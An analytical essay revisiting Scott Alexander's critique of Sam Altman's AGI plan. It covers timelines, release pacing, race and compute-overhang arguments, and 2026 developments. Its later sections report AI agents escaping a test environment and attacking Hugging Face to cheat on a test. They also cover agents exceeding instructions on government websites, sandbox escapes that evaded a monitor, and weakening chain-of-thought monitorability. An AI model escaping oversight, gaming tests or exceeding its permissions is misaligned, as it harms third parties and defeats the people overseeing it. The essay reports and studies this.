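# Scott Alexander's critique of Sam Altman's "Planning for AGI and Beyond"

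## What Altman proposed and how Alexander answered

"Planning for AGI and Beyond", published in February 2023 by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sets out how the company means to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) without a catastrophe. It defines AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Scott Alexander, who had written about AI risk for years, replied around 1 March on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*. He uses "AGI" more loosely, for human-level AI. He later worked on *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress.

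Both posts appeared a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022. In February 2023, its partner Microsoft launched a Bing chatbot, built with OpenAI's help, that was soon in the news for threatening users. OpenAI was also about to release GPT-4, its next large language model. Alexander and others had attacked the company for seeming to give safety a low priority, but he read Altman's statement as the latest of several signals to the contrary.

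### Altman's plan

Altman wrote that the possible benefits of AGI are so large that stopping its development permanently is neither possible nor desirable. He also wrote that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, "could cause grievous harm to the world" if it were misaligned, meaning that it pursued ends its makers did not intend. OpenAI would therefore "operate as if these risks are existential". One commenter at Astral Codex Ten was about to defend the company by suggesting that it might not believe in existential risk, but dropped the defence after rereading that line. Altman and Alexander both treat the risks as existential but disagree about what follows from that.

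Altman's first proposal was iterative deployment, in which OpenAI would release successively stronger systems and learn from each before releasing the next. He thought a gradual transition to AGI was better than a sudden one because it would give people and governments time to see what the technology does and to write rules for it "while the stakes are relatively low". He considered planning without this experience inadequate, since most expert predictions about AI had so far been wrong. He most wanted to avoid having only one chance to get things right.

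Altman also wanted models that are easier to steer. He thought society should agree on very wide limits to what AI may do, and that each user should have a lot of say over how the system behaves within those limits. This requires alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend and keep them controllable. Altman expected to use AI in this research, in the short term to help humans check the outputs of complex models and later to come up with new alignment techniques. He also hoped for a global conversation about how to govern AI systems and share their benefits and access to them.

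Altman's discussion of the longer term dealt with takeoff, the passage from the first AGI to much stronger systems. He thought a slow takeoff would be easier to make safe than a fast one, and he expected that the leading developers might have to coordinate to slow down at critical moments. He did not want AGI itself to come late, though, and wrote that many at OpenAI thought the safest combination was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds". He also wrote that OpenAI would "significantly change" its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of good and harm from releasing models shifted, for instance if releases were accelerating an unsafe race. The post also lists institutional promises, including independent audits and a charter clause about helping a rival instead of racing it.

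### The ExxonMobil analogy

Alexander asks his readers to imagine that ExxonMobil publishes a great statement on climate change. The company says that preventing climate change is its core value, and that it has listened at length to the world's top environmental activists and will follow exactly the path they recommend. It even makes firm commitments. But it plans to do all of this in the future, "when climate change starts to be a real threat".

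An environmentalist reading the statement is touched at first, because the company did not have to write it and has clearly studied the issue. Then the environmentalist starts to wonder whether there is really one easily noticed point at which climate change becomes a threat, whether that point has already passed, and why the company shouldn't start being careful now even if it hasn't. The company expresses no regret about decades of selling oil and apparently plans to keep selling it. The environmentalist tries to understand how it could find its past and present conduct acceptable and still promise exemplary conduct later, and wonders whether the executives are lying. They may instead be honest but biased, because people who earn their living from oil have every reason to wait for a kind of final proof of crisis that never arrives.

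That last worry matters most when Alexander turns to OpenAI, since it doesn't require bad faith from anyone. As Alexander reads the statement, Altman neither apologises for OpenAI's past "normal AI company stuff" nor plans to stop it now, but promises that the company will behave well once it decides that AI is a threat. Alexander grants that this promise is more believable from OpenAI than it would be from an oil company, because there are real arguments for an AI company to move fast now and carefully later.

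Alexander also considers an objection to the comparison. Each additional half degree of warming does more harm, whereas AI, on the objector's view, becomes dangerous only past some specific point. GPT-3 hurt nobody and GPT-4 probably wouldn't either, so the objector sees no reason not to build chatbots now and worry later. A commenter at Astral Codex Ten argued forcefully that because an oil company's ordinary business is harmful today, while OpenAI's will become dangerous only in the future, there is a clear reason to expect OpenAI to change its conduct when the time comes.

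This seems to answer the environmentalist's puzzle, since a person can coherently be relaxed now and careful later. But the same commenter conceded that OpenAI's research had a downside in the present, and Alexander bases his case on that downside.

### Burning timeline

Alexander says the chatbots "burn timeline", a phrase he takes from the people he calls "doomers". It means that they speed up AI progress and so shorten the time left before AI becomes dangerous. A harmless product can do this because it brings in money and talent and advances the state of the art.

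Alexander illustrates the point with forecasts from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions. He writes that in 2022, Metaculus forecasters expected human-like AI in 2040 and superintelligence around 2043. Counting from 2023, that gave alignment researchers twenty years to learn to control superintelligence. Then OpenAI "poured money into AI", and by the time of his post the forecast for superintelligence had moved to 2031. That left researchers eight years, twelve fewer than before, even though no chatbot had hurt anyone.

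He then repairs the oil analogy to fit. Suppose environmentalists are on course to have solar power ready in 2045, and ExxonMobil invents a super-oil that will put every major city under water by 2031. Nobody would be much consoled by a nice statement from the company. This version answers the point about thresholds, since all the harm lies in the future and the company is still to blame for bringing it closer. But it leaves out that alignment researchers study the systems AI companies build, whereas super-oil is of no use to people who design solar panels. Altman insisted on this connection. He wrote that "Our best safety work has come from working with our most capable models" and called it a false dichotomy to discuss safety and capability separately. If so, a year of faster progress leaves alignment researchers less time but also gives them more capable models to study. How much those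 models help is a large part of what the two men disagree about.

The arithmetic also relies on forecasts, which can change without the actual arrival date changing. A forecast could move from 2043 to 2031 because OpenAI brought superintelligence twelve years closer, or because superintelligence was always due around 2031 and ChatGPT showed forecasters this. In the second case, the researchers never had twenty years, and learning so in 2023 probably helped them. Both explanations are presumably partly right, and Alexander does not estimate how much each contributed. Another Astral Codex Ten commenter doubted that OpenAI had "accelerated anything by more than 12 months". If the acceleration was 12 months, the researchers have eight years instead of nine, a much smaller loss than twelve years.

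Alexander adds in parentheses that the move to 2031 "seems kind of like an over-update", that is, an overreaction to the news.

The closest comparison comes from two long-running Metaculus questions. The easier one, Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020), requires a single system that can, among other things, solve the maths section of the SAT, the American college entrance test, from a picture and explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The harder one requires, among other things, assembling a car from instructions and passing a two-hour Turing test against an interrogator who is trying to expose the machine. Later in 2023, The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* described how far both forecasts had moved within about a year. Alexander's 2031 is the year then forecast for the harder question,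 which is about general AI, not superintelligence. He may have taken that forecast to be about superintelligence, or reached the same year another way.

| Date of forecast | First weakly general AI | First general AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | October 2042 | mid-2057 | The Decoder |
| 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 | The Decoder |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | Anthony |
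| Earlier in 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 | Metaculus |
| Second half of 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | Metaculus |

For superintelligence itself one can do a rough sum. In the second half of 2026 Metaculus forecasters expected 28.1 months to pass between weakly general AI and the first superintelligence. Added to September 2027, that gives the beginning of 2030. (Adding two central estimates is not rigorous, and the range around the gap runs from under nine months to nearly ten years.)

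Forecasters did over-update somewhat on the easier question, since January 2026 has passed and they still place the milestone in the future. On the harder question, the forecast moved about a year and a half later, then moved back to a date earlier than the one in 2023. Neither forecast has moved back towards the 2040s. There is also little sign that forecasters in general expect AI progress too soon. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with eighteen months of progress and found that superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated it the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it.

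Alexander's timeline is still a little later than the crowd's. In *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten in June 2026, he defined AGI as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He gave even odds that AI plainly smarter than the top human geniuses in most fields would follow within four years. Adding the two medians gives a date in the late 2030s, so his view has changed little since his earlier parenthetical remark. He also wrote that he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that moved its own dates earlier in 2026.

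These forecasts suggest that eight years, not twenty, was a sensible figure to plan around in 2023. None of them shows who shortened the timeline.

### Caution now or caution later

Taken literally, Alexander's claim that Altman puts caution off to an indefinite future is unfair. Altman wrote in the present tense that "we are becoming increasingly cautious with the creation and deployment of our models". He pointed to alignment work already done, in the change from the first GPT-3 to InstructGPT and ChatGPT, which follow instructions better. He also promised to say more "later this year" about independent audits before new releases. The ExxonMobil statement that Alexander imagined has nothing like this in it.

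The paraphrase is much more accurate about speed, which is what "burning timeline" concerns. Altman gave no example of a model OpenAI had held back or a training run it had delayed, and no measure outsiders could use to tell whether caution was increasing. Every passage in which he considered slowing down is conditional. "At some point" the balance of benefits and harms could shift, and "at some point" it may be important to have outsiders review a system before training starts. He did not say what would count as the shift or who would declare it. He left open the environmentalist's first two questions, whether the threshold is easy to notice and whether it still lies ahead.

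Alexander's claim would have been easier to defend if he had written that OpenAI promised to be careful now about how it releases models and, at some unstated time, to restrain how fast it builds them. He comes close to saying this later in the essay, where he credits the company with having "voluntarily added things that look like commitments". He makes the more sweeping claim in the opening, where it strengthens his analogy.

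### The rest of Alexander's post

Alexander next considers Altman's case for gradual release. He objects that it doesn't support going at full speed, because a company that wanted society to adapt would wait after each release until it had. He then guesses at what OpenAI might really be thinking. "I haven't asked them and I don't know for sure", he writes, so the three arguments he gives are his reconstructions, though he had heard versions of them in debate. The first is that safety-minded companies should keep their lead over less scrupulous rivals and use it later. The second is that research now prevents a sudden jump in ability later, and the third is that an early, survivable accident would alert people to the danger. All three involve giving up a lot of time now to gain a little when it matters most, and Alexander doubts that this would work.

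Alexander then considers the cynical reading, that OpenAI is an ordinary corporation issuing pleasant statements for ordinary corporate reasons. He dislikes this conclusion and says he is trying to resist it, but he can't dismiss it because the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had recently collapsed, and its founder had also made well-written promises to do good. He still decides to welcome Altman's statement. He advises people worried about AI to thank OpenAI, offer to help make the promises firmer, and hold the company to them, while continuing to "prepare for them to betray us".

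## Gradual deployment and warnings from early accidents

Altman's case for iterative deployment rests on three premises: people learn what AI does only by living with real systems, mistakes do little harm while the systems are weak, and releasing AI in many small steps gives society many chances to correct its mistakes. If all three are true, the worst plan would be to build AI in secret and release it only once it is more capable than people.

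Alexander disputed little of this, but he argued that the premises supported a much slower plan than OpenAI's. In his view, a company that wanted society to adjust gradually would release one AI, wait until society had fully adapted to it and alignment researchers had learned everything they could from it, and only then release the next. He wrote at Astral Codex Ten that nobody thought society had "even partially adapted" to ChatGPT or Bing's chatbot, and that GPT-4 was already on its way. He considered OpenAI's approach gradual only in the sense that the company wasn't doing lots of research in secret and then releasing it all at once.

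### The release record

OpenAI's main releases since then are a rough test of which plan it followed.

| Release | Date | Time since the release above |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | |
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 3½ months |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 14 months |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 4 months |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 months |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | by 21 July 2026 | under a year |
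| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | at least 6 weeks |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | by early December 2026 | about 3 months at most |

GPT-5.6 Sol was released no later than the date shown, since SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026) called it OpenAI's latest public model on 21 July. The date for GPT-6 Astra comes from Constantin's *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (2026). The table leaves out smaller releases, such as o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5.2 in December 2025, so the public often had less time with each model than the last column suggests.

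The fourteen months after GPT-4 come closest to Alexander's scheme, but OpenAI's researchers continued their work during that time. In *An Alien Mind*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), recalls that in mid-2023 an internal project gave the first results that made them confident they could scale up the training of reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI first released such a model, o1-preview, more than a year later. If research burns timeline, as Alexander argues, it does so whether or not the company has released the result.

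The later gaps between OpenAI's releases show no sign that the company was waiting for society to absorb each model either. The gaps have not grown, although more capable models would presumably require longer waits because there would be more to absorb.

OpenAI can fairly reply that it hasn't released everything as soon as it could. It finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent about six months testing and adjusting it before release. That was a real delay, though it didn't give the public time to get used to the previous model. OpenAI can also reply that nobody could follow Alexander's scheme exactly, because it is hard to say what it would mean for society to "fully" adapt to a chatbot. People are arguably still adapting to the smartphone. A looser version, in which the company waits until schools, employers and regulators have at least begun to respond, would avoid this problem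 and still be slower than what OpenAI did.

Altman's stated position has since moved closer to Alexander's. In his April statement *Our principles*, Altman (2026) calls iterative deployment one of the most important things OpenAI has figured out. He traces it to GPT-2, an early language model. OpenAI had been nervous about publishing the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), a worry he now considers misplaced. He writes that society has to "contend with each successive level of AI capability", understand it and integrate it, and that this "requires time". He adds that iterative deployment isn't OpenAI's only safety strategy, since the company also has to make safe systems.

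This is nearly the waiting step in Alexander's scheme, but Altman doesn't say how much time society needs or how anyone would know when it was ready for the next level. A little over four months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it presented as a "generational leap".

Even the gradualism Alexander credited to OpenAI looks weaker now. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that on 8 September 2026, five days after Astra came out, OpenAI revealed that a stronger, unreleased model had produced a proof for one of mathematics' seven Millennium Prize problems. People can't adapt to a model they have never used, although any developer will have unreleased models, and one somewhat ahead of the public version is very different from a secret AGI project.

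### Whether releases make the transition gradual

Altman had shown a draft of the post to Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligence for many years. Alexander's complaint is that OpenAI was not gradual enough, but Soares doubted that releasing weak systems would do much to make the important part gradual at all. He expected sharp changes that had little to do with what companies had released beforehand. He also thought that people would still have to get a much stronger system right the first time, even after practicing with weak ones.

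Soares suspected that continuous deployment was partly a rationalisation for carrying on with enjoyable work at the frontier. He also pointed out that a company can learn from its existing systems by studying how they work internally. Altman changed some passages of the draft, but in the final post he kept the sentence stating his preference for a gradual transition over a sudden one, word for word.

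Alexander and Altman differ over how much a weak system can teach us about a strong one. Altman's plan depends on the lessons carrying over, and the evidence so far is mixed. Pachocki calls generalisation the fundamental challenge of alignment. He writes that as models become smarter, they meet situations less and less like their training, and that nobody has a satisfactory theory of what they will do there. In his example from the summer of 2026, the earlier lessons carried over in part. When OpenAI's agents attacked another company's systems, they kept to one limit by not trying to manipulate people, but went against the spirit of other values they had learned elsewhere.

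The sharp change Soares predicted has not happened, but he expected it from systems much more capable than those of 2023. His prediction would not be tested until recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. Pachocki now has "a strong expectation" that the present speed of progress could continue into that stage.

### Whether researchers needed newer models

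Altman's other reason for speed was that safety researchers do their best work with the most capable models. Alexander asked some of them, and they said they already had plenty to do with the existing ones. They could probably do better work with more advanced models, but not overwhelmingly better, and they would most like to understand the current generation properly before the next arrived. One researcher said the arguments for acceleration had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on.

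A few private conversations are weak evidence, but Soares made much the same point to Altman, saying that if progress in capabilities stopped, there would be many years of alignment work to catch up on.

The best example on OpenAI's side is chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a second system checks a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intent. Pachocki describes it as a product of the advances that led to reasoning models, and it became one of OpenAI's main tools for studying how its models behave. Researchers could hardly have developed it with only the chatbots of early 2023. For this technique, at least, Altman was right that safety and capability advance together.

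Two years after o1-preview, newer models are making the tool less reliable. Pachocki wrote in September 2026 that OpenAI's ability to rely on it was "progressively diminishing", partly because models have become much smarter even without writing out their reasoning. In December the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reported the same trend across several developers. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that many of the properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

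*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news summary from 凤凰网, reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models in the tests had managed only problems that would take about six minutes. It also reports that AISI told models to try to leave a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what they can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2, a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, got out without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

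The 45% is less worrying than it sounds, because it excludes the 64% of rounds in which the model refused to try. The model escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all rounds. AISI was also testing a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. The direction of change still matters because oversight is the fallback when alignment fails, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that "Alignment is not solved".

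Alexander's claim therefore looks stronger for 2026 than it was for 2023. Researchers now have the method they lacked in 2023, which required better models, but each new generation of models arrives before they have worked out how to keep the method reliable.

### The fire alarm argument

Alexander also guessed that OpenAI might see some value in accidents. When Bing's chatbot tried to blackmail its users, nobody came to harm and people laughed it off. At some point a stronger AI will do something really frightening, and Alexander's example is a drone that kills a few people. Then everyone would agree that AI is dangerous, and perhaps more talented people would go into alignment, or the rival companies would agree to a truce. The argument needs four things to be true:

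1. A frightening but limited accident comes before any catastrophe.
2. People recognise it as a warning.
3. They respond in a way that helps.
4. Enough time remains for the response to work.

On the last point, Alexander contrasts an accident five years before dangerous superintelligence with one only five months before, which might be too late. None of the four points is a reason to hurry unless going faster now also lengthens the time between the first frightening accident and the truly dangerous systems. That claim depends entirely on the race and compute arguments. If they fail, an accident would be just as good a warning if AI advanced slowly.

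#### The accident

In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a startup that hosts AI models and data, to cheat on the test they were taking. They also got into four other services, which OpenAI did not name, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In late September Altman still called the incident the most severe the company had seen.

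AISI also had an accident in its own testing, in which agents went beyond their task and "took sustained action against real people." AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) counts this as one of several across the sector. Harrison Dupré's *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta found breaches similar to OpenAI's. These accidents were much more serious than Bing's threats and much less serious than Alexander's drone. No catastrophe has followed, so the first premise has held up so far.

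#### Recognition

OpenAI was slow to notice the escape attempts. According to a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *OpenAI's rogue AI agents hacked a private company*, they began on 9 July, and the company supposedly learned what had happened only when the FBI called on 18 or 19 July. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. An accident can serve as a warning only if someone detects it. Alexander takes detection for granted, but AISI expects it to become harder.

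Once the news was out, people in the industry treated it as a warning. Pachocki wrote in a September essay that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He said he expected and hoped for voluntary slowdowns until developers share common safety standards, and he asked governments to make international coordination a top priority. Altman reposted the essay and called it important. By the end of the month the heads of both OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a slowdown, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). President Trump, who had more power than any of them to bring about a slowdown, thought the fears were overblown.

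#### The response

After the attack, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It allowed each kind of work to resume after checking it. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the latest models it meant to release. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 18 August 2026) says that the company's largest planned training run was still on hold and that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays". OpenAI also extended its monitoring to much more of its research, and this monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Mia Glaese, who leads the company's safety work, said that OpenAI was "very far from everything running back to normal".

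OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra sixteen days after that post. On 7 August it had determined that Astra might have a critical level of ability in cyberattack, the most serious category in its safety rules. Pachocki describes Astra as significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, and the company may have judged that its safeguards were good enough by September. But the August finding did not lead to a long halt.

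The second pause was shorter. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that in September an internal research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its latest models on 25 September, a few hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites over the summer. Training resumed on 1 October, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. By then the company had cut frontier training off from the internet, and OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how it used its strongest models to look for ways out of the new environment. OpenAI also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. GPT-6.2 Astra was available to the public by early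 December.

The two pauses were useful responses to a security failure. Together they stopped the main training for about three weeks, though some work stayed suspended for longer. Alexander's argument requires something larger, such as a truce between companies or a concerted effort by governments, and neither has happened. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that "We can't pause" because China wouldn't. Later that month Trump agreed with President Xi Jinping to share information about AI dangers and coordinate on safety, then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

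In early December, the newsletter Transformer counted three major proposals in Congress that would let the government block dangerous models, and none of them is law. In Britain, AISI is working with developers on shared technical standards, but *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says AISI isn't seeking to make them mandatory.

An accident like this one can also be a reason to develop AI faster. Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is that people need them for defence against other AI, and the July attack showed how badly they might need that defence. He also warns that this must not become an excuse for recklessness. When Alexander described the argument that early accidents would serve as warnings, he did not have in mind a warning that makes everyone want a more powerful AI of their own.

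#### The time left

The Metaculus forecasts from the second half of 2026 imply superintelligence around the beginning of 2030, three and a half years after the Hugging Face attack. That is much closer to Alexander's hopeful figure of five years than to his five months. His own estimates leave about a decade. The uncertainty is wide enough that the time could be much shorter than either estimate, and Pachocki expects the next few years to bring jumps in ability at least as large as those of the past three. Governments made little use of the first five months, but they may still use the remaining time well.

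### Where the warning came from

The fire alarm argument would support Altman's plan more directly if the warning had come from a released product. The July incident happened during an internal OpenAI test of two models. GPT-5.6 Sol was already public, but the more capable one was not, and OpenAI had made both less likely to refuse requests for cyberattacks so that it could measure what they could do. The model that got onto the internet in September was also internal. AsiaOne calls the agents on government websites only "OpenAI agents", so they may have been released products.

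The July accident could have happened in the same way at a company that built the same models and released neither. The warning came from building and testing more capable AI, so it does not support the claim that the public has to use these systems before anyone learns they are dangerous. The accident also weakens Altman's premise that the stakes are low in the early stages. He was thinking of the early models in a series, but each model now also has an early stage before release, when it can already do harm and people outside the company have had no chance to adapt to it. OpenAI acknowledged in August that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. Waiting longer between releases would not reduce those risks unless the company also slowed its pre-release work.

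## Moving fast now to gain time later: the race and compute arguments

A company that slows its research as well as its releases falls behind its rivals. Altman also feared that delay would let computing power accumulate and make the eventual takeoff faster. Alexander develops both worries into full arguments on OpenAI's behalf. In each, the company moves quickly now so that it can slow down when AI becomes dangerous.

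### The race argument

Scott Alexander argues at Astral Codex Ten that alignment researchers can learn more from some AI systems than from others. An industrial robot arm from the 1970s would have taught them nothing useful. The language models of 2023 were better, because researchers could study how to stop them from saying bad words, though not yet how to stop an AGI from inventing superweapons. A year of research just before dangerous AI arrives should therefore be worth more than a year now.

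According to the race argument, "the good people" (usually those making the argument) have a lead of perhaps two years over "the bad people" (usually some combination of Mark Zuckerberg and China). They can stop for two years without falling behind, but only once. Stopping now would give researchers two extra years to work with chatbots, while stopping in five or ten years would give them two extra years to work with systems that can almost build superweapons. The good people should therefore go at full speed until then.

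This depends heavily on the rivals. To use invented dates, suppose that as of 2023 the careful company could reach dangerous AI in 2033 and its rivals in 2035.

| What the company does | Dangerous AI arrives | Years of research on weaker systems | Years on nearly dangerous systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses for two years in 2023 | 2035 | 12 | 0 |
| Pauses in 2033, and rivals keep their pace | 2035 | 10 | 2 |
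| Pauses in mid-2030, after its success has sped up its rivals | 2031 | 7½ | ½ |

In the second row, researchers have twelve years either way, so the late pause is a net gain if a late year is worth even slightly more than an early one. In the third row, the company's products have drawn so much money and talent into AI that its rivals arrive four years sooner, only six months behind it. Half a year of late research has to make up for four and a half lost years, so a late year must be worth more than nine early ones. Alexander thinks what actually happened was much more like the third row.

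### Compute overhang

Altman made a version of the compute argument himself, writing that if AGI came soon, takeoff would probably be slower because there would be "less of a compute overhang", and coordination would probably be easier. Copies that readers made in 2023 have this passage in the post's first footnote and again in the main text beside it. Some later copies leave out the footnotes, so the passage is easy to miss. There is no evidence that OpenAI withdrew it. A March 2026 copy, Longterm Wiki's *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, still links to a note at the same place, and OpenAI's October 2025 update notice concerns only the company's structure.

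A compute overhang is computing power that already exists but AI methods cannot yet exploit. Suppose the computing power available for AI doubles every year, and AGI requires one new method. If researchers find the method this year, they can apply it only to this year's computers and must wait five years for 32 times as much computing power. If they find it five years from now, the larger computers will already be running, so they can use those five years' worth of growth about as fast as they can train the models. AGI comes later in the second case, but the time from AGI to much stronger systems is shorter.

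Alexander's reconstruction focuses more on software. He supposes that people could probably handle an AI a little smarter than they are ("IQ 200"), but perhaps not one with an IQ of 1000. The goal is to make the time between the two as long as possible. AIs at the lower level would be dangerous enough to be worth studying but probably still on our side most of the time, so they could do some of the alignment research.

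If researchers have found all the easy improvements in algorithms by the time an AI reaches IQ 200, it can become much smarter only by getting more computers, which is slow and hard to hide. A company that has just spent $100 million on computers needs time to raise $1 billion for the next ones, and people would probably notice if a rogue AI ordered a giant computer from Nvidia. But if researchers have held back, the AI could find the remaining easy improvements itself and reach IQ 1000 on much less hardware, without anyone noticing.

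Altman's argument works only if the supply of computing power grows slowly or OpenAI cannot affect it, while Alexander's requires that the easy algorithmic gains run out.

### Three conditions

Alexander thinks moving fast now makes sense only if it gains time later, a little time later is worth a lot of time now, and everyone does their part at the end. He is sceptical of all three conditions.

Alexander doubts the first condition because earlier leads disappeared quickly. DeepMind thought it was establishing a lead, but OpenAI caught up. OpenAI then thought it was establishing one, but at least Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable models within months of its GPT models. Within a few months of DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, "random nobody startups" had produced Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. He challenges the second condition by citing alignment researchers who told him they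 already had plenty to do.

The third requires that companies now racing become "model citizens" when the stakes are highest, and that they spend their lead on safety rather than on selling lucrative products. It also requires governments to respond sensibly to an AI crisis. If anyone fails, the early time is lost for no benefit.

These objections mostly concern the race argument. They don't show that a slower start would avoid a compute overhang, and Alexander didn't return to that subject until a year later.

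The best defence of OpenAI's position came from two outsiders who tried to write something Altman would recognise as his own view, although neither fully believed it. They concede that a slow takeoff after a long wait would be safer than one soon, but argue that it is also harder to achieve. In 2023 a handful of Western companies led the field, and most took AI risk seriously. Every year of delay could add more companies, stronger commercial pressure and Chinese competitors, making an agreement to slow down harder to reach. Delay could also create an overhang, and a ban on large training runs certainly would.

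The case for gaining time later is also stronger because regulators usually respond to technology they can see, and developers can use one generation of AI to help align the next if the step between them is small enough.

This improves on the race argument because it doesn't require any one company to keep a lead. One reader of the defence guessed that better algorithms and better hardware contribute about equally to progress, so a six-month pause now would shorten the later period by about three months. If so, the argument requires a later month to be worth more than two present months, which is much easier to believe than nine to one. But the guess leaves out the effect on rivals. Another reader objected that companies can't choose a slow takeoff, because takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology, and that they can only make AGI come sooner and hope a slow takeoff follows.

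### Who leads in late 2026

OpenAI did not keep a large lead. In December 2026 the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with the best Chinese models some months behind. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, has also been growing faster than OpenAI. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, put OpenAI's revenue growth at three to four times a year and Anthropic's at ten times. These figures leave out Google's Gemini. Revenue matters for the race because it pays for more computing power.

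Public models are an imperfect guide to who is ahead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that companies have unreleased models stronger than the ones they sell ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement). A company therefore can't know exactly how far ahead it is, yet under the race argument it should stop for as long as its lead lasts and no longer. If it overestimates its lead, a less careful rival overtakes it.

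The argument is stronger if "the good people" means the leading American companies as a group, since they are still ahead of China. But their lead is a few months, much less than two years, and they could use it only if they first agreed to a truce among themselves and stopped together.

Alexander now sees another use for the American lead. In *Introducing Plan A*, published in July 2026, he discusses the AI Futures Project's proposal that the United States and China regulate AI jointly. The United States cannot safely slow down alone, because China could continue and gain a dangerous advantage. But China has a reason to accept a joint agreement, since it is losing the race and would be better off with an enforced tie. The lead therefore helps to get the agreement, and no company has to judge when to use it up.

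### OpenAI's chips and data centers

In early 2024, a year after Altman wrote about compute overhang, the Wall Street Journal reported that he was seeking up to $7 trillion to expand the production of AI chips. Palazzolo and Gardizy inferred in *The Most Exciting Thing About Altman's Chip Dream* that he thought a shortage of servers was the only obstacle to superintelligence.

Alexander replied with rough arithmetic in *Sam Altman Wants $7 Trillion*. Each full generation of GPT had cost about 30 times as much to train as the one before. GPT-4 cost about $100 million, so at that rate GPT-6 would cost $75 billion and GPT-7 $2 trillion. If Altman didn't get his money, companies would still build the necessary chip factories and power plants, but piecemeal and over decades. Alexander preferred this because it left more time to prepare. He pointed out that Altman's own overhang argument also supported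 slower building, since AI that already makes full use of the available chips can then grow only as fast as the chip supply. He wrote that people who had trusted OpenAI because of that argument "are feeling betrayed right now".

Altman's ambitions continued to grow. By one count, OpenAI secured up to $1.5 trillion in computing deals in 2025. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* examines his wish for a factory that could produce a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week. OpenAI has also talked of 250 gigawatts by 2033, which would cost around $10 trillion. Much of this may never get built. Most of the deals came with few details, OpenAI can probably scale them back, and the total may count some of the money twice. Still, in his April 2026 statement Altman described the company as "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small".

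This removes the bottleneck his 2023 argument relied on. If usable computing power quadruples each year instead of doubling, a method found after five years could run on 1,024 times the starting amount instead of 32 times. Even with no overhang, the compute used by AI systems could double twice as often after the first AGI.

One reply is that an overhang consists of idle chips. If every new chip goes straight into an AI data center, developers get constant feedback, and progress is steep but without a sudden jump. A participant in the debate who worked on AI chips added that hardware designed for today's networks might not suit a very different kind of AI. These are fair points against the most extreme scenarios, but chips now used to serve customers can often be used later to train or run a better model of the same general kind. And if progress is steep enough, people have about as little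 time to respond as they would with a sudden jump.

Others reply that investors will pay for the chips anyway once AI is profitable. That reduces OpenAI's share of the blame but creates a problem for the original argument. Alexander compares AI investment to an epidemic, in which each generation of models must excite enough investors, or cut costs enough, to make the next one possible. If so, the supply of chips depends on how well AI is doing. A company that hurries to release impressive models uses up existing computing power but also persuades people to build much more.

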